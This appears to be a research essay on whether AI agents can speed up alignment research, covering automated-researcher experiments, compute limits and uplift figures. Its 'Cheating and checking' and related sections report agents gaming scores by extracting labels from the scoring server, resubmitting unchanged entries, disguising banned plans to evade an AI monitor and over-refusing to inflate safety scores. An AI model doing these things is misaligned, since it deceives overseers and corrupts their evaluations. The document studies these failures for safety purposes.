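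Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents then worked a total of 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97, costing about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as using tools for looking inside models. They shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. A separate server held the correct labels and scored the agents' predictions.

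One of their better methods, with a PGR of 0.93, looked inside the strong model for a pattern that distinguished good replies from bad ones. It gave extra weight to examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher, then adjusted the student to prefer the same reply regardless of the order in which the two appeared. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the agents' successful research directions to fail.

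The comparison is a little unfair to the people. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, so the agents worked about seven times as many hours, and they were also free to invent new methods while the people tuned old ones. Nobody knows how long people would have needed to reach 0.97, so the experiment doesn't provide a speed-up for the field-year calculation.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

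The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging answers to mathematics problems and judging code. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. According to Anthropic, the second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. This method relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

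The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the model's judgement of helpful replies by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. It uses the strong model's own guesses to help find and correct labels that the teacher probably got wrong. On this data, Sonnet 4's guesses were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had asked for the guesses badly, by making the model choose between A and B without reasoning first.

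According to the technical report, the method that failed in production had scored only 0.78 and was not the agents' best. The failed test is therefore weak evidence against their best method, though Anthropic hasn't reported a successful production test of that method either. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's summary both describe the failed method as the agents' best.

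Agents can test ideas quickly only on small models, but people would need alignment methods that work on the most capable ones. If many of the ideas fail on larger models, the number of research hours that fit into the window will greatly overstate the progress.

### Turning days into research

Agents don't need to sleep, while a person with a 40-hour job works less than a quarter of the 168 hours in a week. Nine agents working without a break for five days would have put in 1,080 hours, so the 800 they worked is about three-quarters of the maximum.

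Developers can also run more copies, and future models may think much faster than people. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R and D*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines an AI company whose workforce grows 50-fold, to 200,000 AI copies. Each copy is as good as the best human researchers and works 50 times as fast. Working round the clock contributes a factor of about three, and faster thinking and better coordination contribute the remaining factor of about 17. This gives the company 2,500 times as much labour, but the author's best guess is that its algorithms would improve only about 20 times faster, because it has no more chips than before.

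Extra copies also get in each other's way. In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R and D*, the author tries out a harsh penalty, probably from studies of software engineering, under which *n* workers do only *n*^0.4 times the work of one. Nine agents would then do the work of about 2.4, 50 would do the work of about five, and a thousand would do the work of about 16. By contrast, one agent that thinks nine times as fast would do nearly nine times the work, as long as it isn't waiting for experiments.

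AI agents may coordinate better than human programmers, since they can read one another's results almost immediately. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) had a team of agents criticize proposals before running them and share both successes and failures. The team needed 34 experiments to train a small language model to a certain standard, while a single agent needed 65. How agents share results also matters. Wen and colleagues got the best results by copying every finding into each agent's workspace, where the agent could come across results it wouldn't have known to search for.

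Sharing doesn't prevent all duplication. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared notes but still built the same two software features twice within 13 minutes. Each could see finished work but often didn't know what the other was about to try.

### Agents that have the same ideas

Anthropic also ran nine agents without giving them different starting directions. They soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own answers. They made slower progress and finished with a lower score, though it was still almost three times the human baseline. So a few vague sentences of direction from people made a large difference. Detailed instructions did harm, because agents that had to follow a fixed workflow couldn't run a small test of an idea before committing to it.

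A comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R and D* suggests that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each. If so, the number of copies would be a poor guide to the number of discoveries. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites evidence that language models' ideas cluster in a few areas, and suggests that adding agents may not solve this.

But agents can sometimes make progress without much variety in their methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August follow-up on ten alignment failures, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that 98 per cent of the methods for one failure used the same basic kind of training. Scores kept rising even as variety declined slightly. Convergence seems to do the most harm when agents settle on a poor approach, and it is hard to know in advance which approaches to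 an unsolved problem are poor.

Agents also get stuck in their own past work. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four that split the same total budget. The four did 21 per cent better on a programming contest but no better at improving the training of a small language model. In both arrangements, the agents progressed more slowly and made smaller and smaller changes as their records grew.

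Tan and colleagues found that a stalled team improved more when they erased its agents' memories and kept only the best solution so far. Over another 30 attempts per agent, the team's best score on the contest rose by 9.2 per cent with the reset and 1.4 per cent without it, and the reset run cost about 40 per cent less. Repeating the reset helped less each time, partly because the solutions were approaching the best score possible. Some of what looks like a limit on parallel research may therefore be poor organization, which developers could fix before the window opens.

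### Experiments that have to wait

Many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Each training run in the April experiment took less than two hours because the models were small. Each agent worked for about 89 hours, enough for at least 44 runs one after another. If a thousand times as many agents divided the same 800 hours of work perfectly, they would finish in about five minutes, which isn't long enough for one run.

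The table shows roughly how many experiments fit one after another into windows of different lengths, with no time in between for thinking.

| Length of one experiment | Two-week window | Three-month window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 672 | 4,368 | 17,472 |
| 2 hours | 168 | 1,092 | 4,368 |
| 1 day | 14 | 91 | 364 |
| 3 weeks | 0 | 4 | 17 |

The half-hour row matches the length of the training runs in the August follow-up. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. If each experiment took a day instead of half an hour, a two-week window would fit only 14 in succession. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, so that researchers can reserve the long runs for the most promising ideas.

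Current agents don't use the available time especially well. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) found that they often left chips idle and ran experiments one at a time when they could have run them in parallel. Agents should waste less time as they get better at scheduling, but better scheduling won't shorten individual training runs.

### Enough chips for small experiments

At $22 an hour each, 10,000 agents could work around the clock for two weeks for about $74 million. A leading AI company could afford that. But that price is for research with experiments on very small models, and research on the company's best model would cost far more.

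Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula to show how a chip shortage could limit AI research. If chips and labour have equal weight, the formula is:

*pace = (½ × chips^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

Chips and labour are expressed as multiples of today's amounts, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. In Forethought's example, ρ is −0.2. With the same number of chips, 100 times as much labour makes research about 6 times as fast, and 10,000 times as much makes it about 15 times as fast. Even unlimited labour can't make research much more than 30 times as fast as today.

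Nobody knows whether this value of ρ is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used two models to estimate how easily labour replaces chips. Labour replaces chips easily in one model but hardly at all in the other, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed.

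Alignment experiments often need fewer chips, but the failed production test is a reason not to rely on that too much. If researchers have to repeat every promising result on a large model, the supply of chips will limit how many results they can use, however easily agents produce them.

### Cheating and checking

The agents also looked for ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents could run the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

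Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected. Still, agents that can score themselves as often as they like will sometimes keep a lucky result, so the tests on new tasks are more convincing than the 0.97.

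Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. But they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce methods that are hard to verify.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a paper from researchers at Arcadia Impact, suggests that reviewing agents' work is already becoming a problem. In their experiments, four to six agents produce about 200 findings in 16 hours. Checking these at 15 minutes each would take one person 50 hours, more than a normal working week. The agents' descriptions of their work also become harder to understand as a run goes on.

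In one case, the human researcher thought a run had gone well but had missed that one agent submitted more than ten nearly identical entries, hoping for a lucky score. The team discovered this when it questioned the agents partway through. The duplicate entries didn't ruin the run.

Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect errors to become harder to find. If developers train agents to win human approval, the agents will learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, leaving the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

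Arcadia had another encouraging result on a different task, where the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they designed harder tests for themselves and then solved the problem properly. The researchers called this their most successful run, and a repeat went much the same way. Agents may therefore be able to take over some of the test design, although two runs of a single task are thin evidence.

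### What the last 10 per cent costs

Leike's arithmetic for the speed-up left out the time that AI needs for its own share of the work. Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented in 1967, counts that time as well. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science, where even a brilliant AI may have to wait for a telescope or a safety certificate. If *h* is the share of a project that stays at human speed, and the rest runs *s* times as fast, then:

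*speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)*

Suppose a project would take people 100 days on their own. If agents take over 90 days of the work and do it 100 times as fast, their part takes 0.9 days. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 10.9 days, about 9 times as fast. If only one day of work is left to people, the project takes just under two days, about 50 times as fast.

| Share that stays at human speed | Speed-up of the whole project | Work done in a three-month window |
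|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 months |
| 25% | 3.9 | 12 months |
| 10% | 9.2 | 27.5 months |
| 5% | 16.8 | 4.2 years |
| 1% | 50.3 | 12.6 years |
| none | 100 | 25 years |

If the whole alignment field sped up this much, the 10 per cent row would give about 2.3 field-years of research, less than the rough total of four for 2018 to 2025. The 1 per cent row would give about three times that total.

If 10 per cent of the work runs at human speed, doubling the window from three months to six would yield 55 months of work. Keeping the window at three months and halving the human-speed share to 5 per cent would yield 50. Cutting that share to 1 per cent would yield as much as extending the window to more than 16 months.

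Faster agents would make much less difference. If they worked 1,000 times as fast as people, but people still did 10 per cent of the work, the overall speed-up would rise only from 9.2 to 9.9. A 500-fold speed-up would require people to do less than 0.2 per cent of the work, however fast the agents were.

The formula assumes that every step is necessary, which may be too pessimistic. Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for poor research taste by trying very many ideas, so people might not have to choose the best ones. A commenter on *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* similarly concedes that choosing experiments very well could partly compensate for experiments being slow, but still expects the slowest step to hold back the rest. The human share could also grow, for instance if agents produce more work that people have to check, or get better at hiding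 their cheating.

We can't tell from the April experiment how much of the project's time was human work, because the five days cover only the agents' part. People had already chosen the problem, built the datasets and removed shortcuts from them, and afterwards they tested the methods elsewhere. If this human work took 30 days, agents ten times as fast would have shortened the whole project from 35 days to 30.5.

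People still do similar tasks in industry. In *MLE Agents* (2026), which is about agents that improve recommendation systems, engineers set the objective, work out why agents fail and decide what to release. In alignment, one such task is choosing what to measure. Cotton-Barratt prioritizes developing better measures so that automated experimenters have something useful to aim at.

People can do some of this before the window opens. If they need a month to design a good test and don't start until the window opens, they will use up a third of a three-month window before the agents can start work on that problem.

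## Ten alignment failures fixed by AI: whether the window has opened

Researchers have already published benchmarks for some alignment problems, such as how often a model lies under pressure, flatters its user or helps with a disguised harmful request. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports AI agents' results on ten such problems. The agents beat experienced researchers' ideas on all seven problems that those researchers tried. This is the best evidence so far that the window has started to open, but only for tasks that can be graded by their outcomes.

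### Five agents and 48 hours

Chen and colleagues ran a separate project for each failure. Four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five more agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel to retrain a small open model that showed the failure severely. They worked for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving.

An agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing how it performed, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

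The score worked like the PGR in the April experiment, but measured how far training moved the original model towards a perfect result. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which the program combined with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third would therefore score zero.

Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, to see whether the improvement carried over to a new setting. They disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

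| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Hours until the agents beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | pursues a measure of success instead of what the user wants | 96% | 0 |
| Deception | says what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 14.5 |
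| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | no human ideas |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | no human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | no human ideas |
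| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

On the hidden benchmarks, the top method improved on the original model for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then tested the retrained models with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents situations to provoke bad behaviour, and the retrained models did better in almost every comparison.

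Several of these failures are still not fully fixed. On sycophancy, the agents tried more than 200 methods and closed about a quarter of the gap.

The check on general ability was also lenient. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A method failed the check only if the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points, so the check could rule out a collapse in ability but not a smaller loss that still mattered.

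### When a better score stops meaning a safer model

The results depended heavily on which benchmarks people had chosen. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues gave three teams of agents one jailbreak benchmark each. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods produced an average change close to zero on three others. Chen and colleagues concluded that agents should work on as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to know in advance which one will produce a general improvement.

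Even with several benchmarks, the later gains may have been partly illusory. On Petri's scale of 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst behaviour, the original model scored 7.5 for deception. A mid-ranked method lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. The agents' progress from the mid-ranked method to the winning one made no detectable difference to the model's honesty in the audit. The pattern for prompt injection was similar, with scores of 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

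Chen and colleagues suggest that there may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or that such small models couldn't become much safer. They checked only four methods for each of two failures, so further progress could also have been too slow to detect. But if the pattern is common, benchmark scores will overstate the amount of useful research that agents do in a given window.

In two runs of a week each on larger open models, twelve agents per model tried to reduce ten failures at once. Fixing one failure rarely made another much worse. However, the highest-scoring models refused too many harmless requests, which was another way to get a good score. Chen and colleagues had expected this and set a limit on refusals beforehand, so they rejected those models.

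They also looked for cheating in 1,601 runs and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Other agents made their training data imitate a benchmark's format or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. One resubmission reached the top three for the alignment failure it targeted, but none of the reported methods came from cheating.

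Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* expresses cautious optimism that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning. A model that reasoned less openly could have a low rate of detected cheating only because it hid the cheating better.

### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

The human ideas came from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a training method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

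The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. Running five agents for that long would cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips used for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

However, the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and try again, while the agents made about 150 attempts per failure. If every attempt on either side had the same chance of being the best, the agents, with 150 attempts against about four, would still win 97 per cent of the time on any one failure, and would win on all seven about four times in five. Winning on all seven is therefore weak evidence that agents have better ideas. It is much better evidence that they can keep testing and improving ideas without help, which is a large part of what they would do inside the window.

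The scoring rule was also hard on people who had only one attempt. On reward hacking, power seeking and social bias, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero. An idea could miss a positive score by failing to improve just one benchmark, a problem the researcher might have corrected on a second try.

On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were basically the same. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure. The agent added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement in them was true, so the model had to learn to recognise falsehoods instead of contradicting everything. This addition looks more like a good refinement than a new idea.

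Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison either. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. They also acknowledge that researchers at leading companies might have done better. The opening threshold is the level of top human researchers, so beating this group's untested proposals isn't enough to reach it.

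### Starting the agents from human ideas

To test human ideas as starting points, Chen and colleagues began 30 new runs from one idea each, telling the agents to implement it faithfully, improve it and abandon it only after a fair try. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction.

Giving each agent on a team a different human idea didn't help either. On jailbreaks, these teams started with more varied methods, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

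This seems to conflict with Anthropic's April experiment, in which a few vague sentences of direction made a large difference, possibly because the August agents had already read a survey of published research. In a small sycophancy test without internet access, agents given the survey closed 29 per cent of the gap, compared with 21 per cent for agents without it, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

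If that difference is real, the agents were already relying on human ideas, so one more added little. They may not need extra advice on failures that people have studied for years. Their results are much weaker evidence of how they would do on a problem with no literature to survey.

### A weaker model helps align a stronger one

In most of these experiments, a strong model retrained much weaker ones. Inside the window, though, AI systems would have to help align successors more capable than themselves. Chen and colleagues therefore also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

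Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. That set had about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

That figure is easy to misread, because Anthropic's production training has to deal with far more than ten failures, whereas Sonnet 5 could concentrate on the audit that supplied its final score. Sonnet 5 was also limited to writing training data, because people had set the training method. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through a lot of further reinforcement learning, which could bring the bad behaviour back.

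The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A chain of models, each aligning a slightly stronger successor, would need small steps like this one, but one trial can't show that the process would keep working over many steps. The result is still encouraging, because the method Anthropic tried on a production model in April made no clear difference.

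### How a wrong safety assessment could pass every check

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn that safety assessments could be convincing but wrong even without scheming. Their warning is mainly about fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success.

Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement on them is systematically wrong. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because it is hard to write down a rule for it, but it isn't dangerous because people can easily tell whether an AI got it right. One dangerous task is deciding how much a test result reveals about an AI's behaviour outside the test. Another is combining many results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming.

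An error could pass unnoticed like this:

1. Nobody can test the next model's alignment directly, so an agent designs a substitute, such as a test of honesty.
2. The agent overestimates how much the test reveals. Reviewers accept this because they tend to make the same mistake, and because the agent's training rewarded work that reviewers liked.
3. Other agents develop training methods that raise the score on the test, so the same flaw affects all their results.
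4. An agent or a person combines these results into a safety assessment and counts them as independent pieces of evidence.
5. The company trusts the assessment and deploys the new model, which then helps to assess its own successor.

The fourth step can cause a disaster even when every study is sound. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is scheming, then read ten papers that each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10 per cent chance that this theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The probability is then about 5 per cent, roughly 50 times higher.

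Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make most of the important judgements at first. Later, agents would invent the tests, choose the research directions and write the safety assessments, while people acted more like a funder reading grant holders' reports. But agents already make smaller judgements in tasks that look objective. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous conversation.

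Developers could try to train agents for fuzzy work in two ways. They could train them on related tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over, but they would need to judge the agents' fuzzy work to find out whether it had. Or they could divide a hard question into easier ones. In AI debate, for example, two systems argue until a person only has to settle one disputed point. Such methods work best when the answers combine by simple logic, and Bowkis and colleagues know of none that deals well with many uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

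Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason for choosing their ten problems. They consider these problems comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark measures whether a method works, so the result doesn't depend on fallible human judgement. They accept that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

This division is sensible, but the benchmarks also depend on human judgement. Before using one, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses, and decided whether it measured the right behaviour. People also have to decide how much a good score should reassure them. A scheming model could score well on all ten failures, and a rare or new failure may have no benchmark.

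### Agents on tasks without a good score

Agents did much worse on a task of this kind in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a paper from Arcadia Impact. The researchers asked agents to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had spread through the AI safety community, and an AI judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed.

The agents had noticed that the same text could score 3.0 or 5.75, so they kept resubmitting it for a better score. When the researchers told them to try something new, they changed some phrasing, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting. A repeat with a different model had much the same result. The researchers had told the agents what to conclude, which may have encouraged bad behaviour, so this was not a fair test of open-ended research. But it does show that an AI judge can't simply replace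 a good benchmark.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured one fuzzy skill more directly. They asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety projects, kept 92 pairs with a clear favourite, and tested whether models preferred the same proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time.

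With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the models had too little opportunity to reason. The researchers' preferences also may not predict which projects would succeed. But most models scored close to chance, including some that were excellent at long programming tasks, so skill at research with a clear score doesn't seem to guarantee this kind of judgement.

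Models do better at judging arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning on questions that experiments can't settle. In the largest test, models rate objections to positions in philosophy and AI risk, and score well if their ratings agree with experts' ratings. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 on the whole index, where guessing gives 0 and the best achievable score is about 91.

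Scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach the limit of the largest test around August 2027. But one researcher rated nearly all its arguments, so a model could learn to match that person's judgement and still be poor at deciding what to investigate.

Progress on fuzzy tasks may also be hard to see as it happens. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how models got steadily better at building an AI debate experiment long before any of their attempts would have looked useful to a researcher. A low success rate today therefore doesn't rule out a sudden improvement soon. General benchmarks, however, may make AI look readier for this research than it is. *Benchmarking real work* points out that they contain too few fuzzy tasks, because such tasks are hard to grade.

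### A window that opens in stages

This suggests that the window will open at different times for different kinds of alignment research. It may already be opening for problems with several good benchmarks and a large literature. Experiments that aren't graded by a single score could come next, since Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Choosing what to measure and judging whether a model is safe would probably come last.

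If the window opens in stages, the last stage could be very short. Suppose AI becomes too dangerous to use in December 2027. If the window for outcome-gradable tasks opened in August 2026, it lasts 16 months. If AI becomes good at fuzzy tasks only in August 2027, the window for those lasts four months. For the first year, agents could produce thousands of benchmark results, but people would have to work out what the results meant for the safety of the next model.

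Higher scores on the same ten failures wouldn't show that agents had also improved at fuzzy tasks. Safety assessments that convinced reviewers wouldn't show it either, since agents could learn to write those without getting better at judging safety. Bowkis and colleagues propose tests in which somebody knows the right answer but the agents don't. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from a real project that finished after the agents' training data ended, and see whether they continued it as well as people did. They could also have agents forecast sets of related events, to test whether the agents can combine evidence that isn't independent.

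They also propose testing how well reviewers catch errors. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with help from other agents. If the second team reliably caught errors that people alone missed, there would be more reason to trust automated research that people can't fully check.

A follow-up to the August experiment could also test whether the agents can choose what to measure. Researchers would describe a failure in words and leave the agents to design the benchmarks as well as the training methods. A separate group would then audit the retrained models in ways the agents had never seen. The agents would pass if the models behaved well in these audits for many different failures, including some with little published research. Passing would still leave some doubt about superhuman AI, because people can recognise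 bad behaviour in today's small models but might not recognise it in a much more capable one.

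## OpenAI, Anthropic and METR measurements: uplift as an early sign

Another way to tell whether the window is opening is to measure how much AI already helps researchers with ordinary work. Researchers call this uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a person's output or a field's rate of progress. Published figures range from a slowdown to a fourfold gain, but they often measure different things. It helps to separate the share of code AI writes, the tasks it completes unaided, a researcher's output, and the field's rate of progress.

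Suppose a research team spends half its time programming, and AI then takes over that work and writes 100 per cent of the code. AI may still complete only a third of the team's research tasks unaided, because the rest need a person to make a decision. Each researcher's output can at most double, since the other half of the job takes as long as before. If the team's experiments have to share the same chips, its rate of progress might rise by only 30 per cent.

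### Eight times as much code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

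People also use AI for work they would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one type of error in Anthropic's software. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic says it wouldn't have been done without AI, so those four years don't count as time saved.

Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much the extra code had raised researchers' output. In his simplest model, AI helps only with programming:

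*increase in output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)*

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code makes their output 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as high.

The model assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of other work by writing more code. If that is harder than Kwa assumed, the estimate hardly changes, staying between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions. Researchers would then spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more than eight times as productive to explain the increase, which would free up a lot of time for other work.

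The quality of the code matters more. In an early-2025 trial by METR, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is similarly bloated, and AI helps less with important code than with unimportant code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. His central guess is 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

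### What a researcher gets done

A randomized trial should measure output better than counting lines of code. In a trial METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

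AI tools have improved greatly since the first trial, so the slowdown it found is now mostly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones 4 per cent less, but neither result ruled out a small slowdown.

METR considers even these results unreliable and thinks the real benefit was probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had therefore held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most. This problem gets worse as AI improves, so this kind of trial may stop working when its results would matter most for estimating the window.

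Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had helped them. The median answer was that AI made their tasks three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. For example, someone might use AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day, without the chart mattering much to the project. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

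Anthropic's own poll gave a higher figure. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people from its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, saying it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's objections included the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the survey. The March poll was larger, but it still relied on people imagining how they would work without tools they now use every day. METR recommends asking managers instead, because they may judge their staff's productivity less generously than the staff do.

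### What AI can finish alone

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. This ratio only measures how long the agents ran, so it doesn't show that output rose fourfold. A failed overnight run would count as much as a successful one. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents wrote.

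OpenAI's success rates are more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures from a second OpenAI report in November:

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | | 25% |

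These are OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished without human help. They cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and researchers are unlikely to delegate a task that an agent would obviously fail. The estimates therefore don't show that AI can do nearly half of OpenAI's research. Researchers will probably also delegate harder work as agents improve, so the success rate could stay flat while the agents get much better.

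OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it aims to build an automated AI researcher that would work on alignment as well as on making AI more capable. The intern still depends on people to define its tasks, so it falls short of the opening threshold. The automated researcher might reach it, depending on how much human direction it needs.

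In a broader measure, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. By Leike's arithmetic, automating 26 per cent of the work would multiply output by about 1.35. The actual gain is probably higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

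*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Anthropic probably handed over the easiest work first, so the trend could slow well before it reaches the tasks that alignment depends on most.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time. For Mythos Preview in April 2026,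 this rose to 64 per cent.

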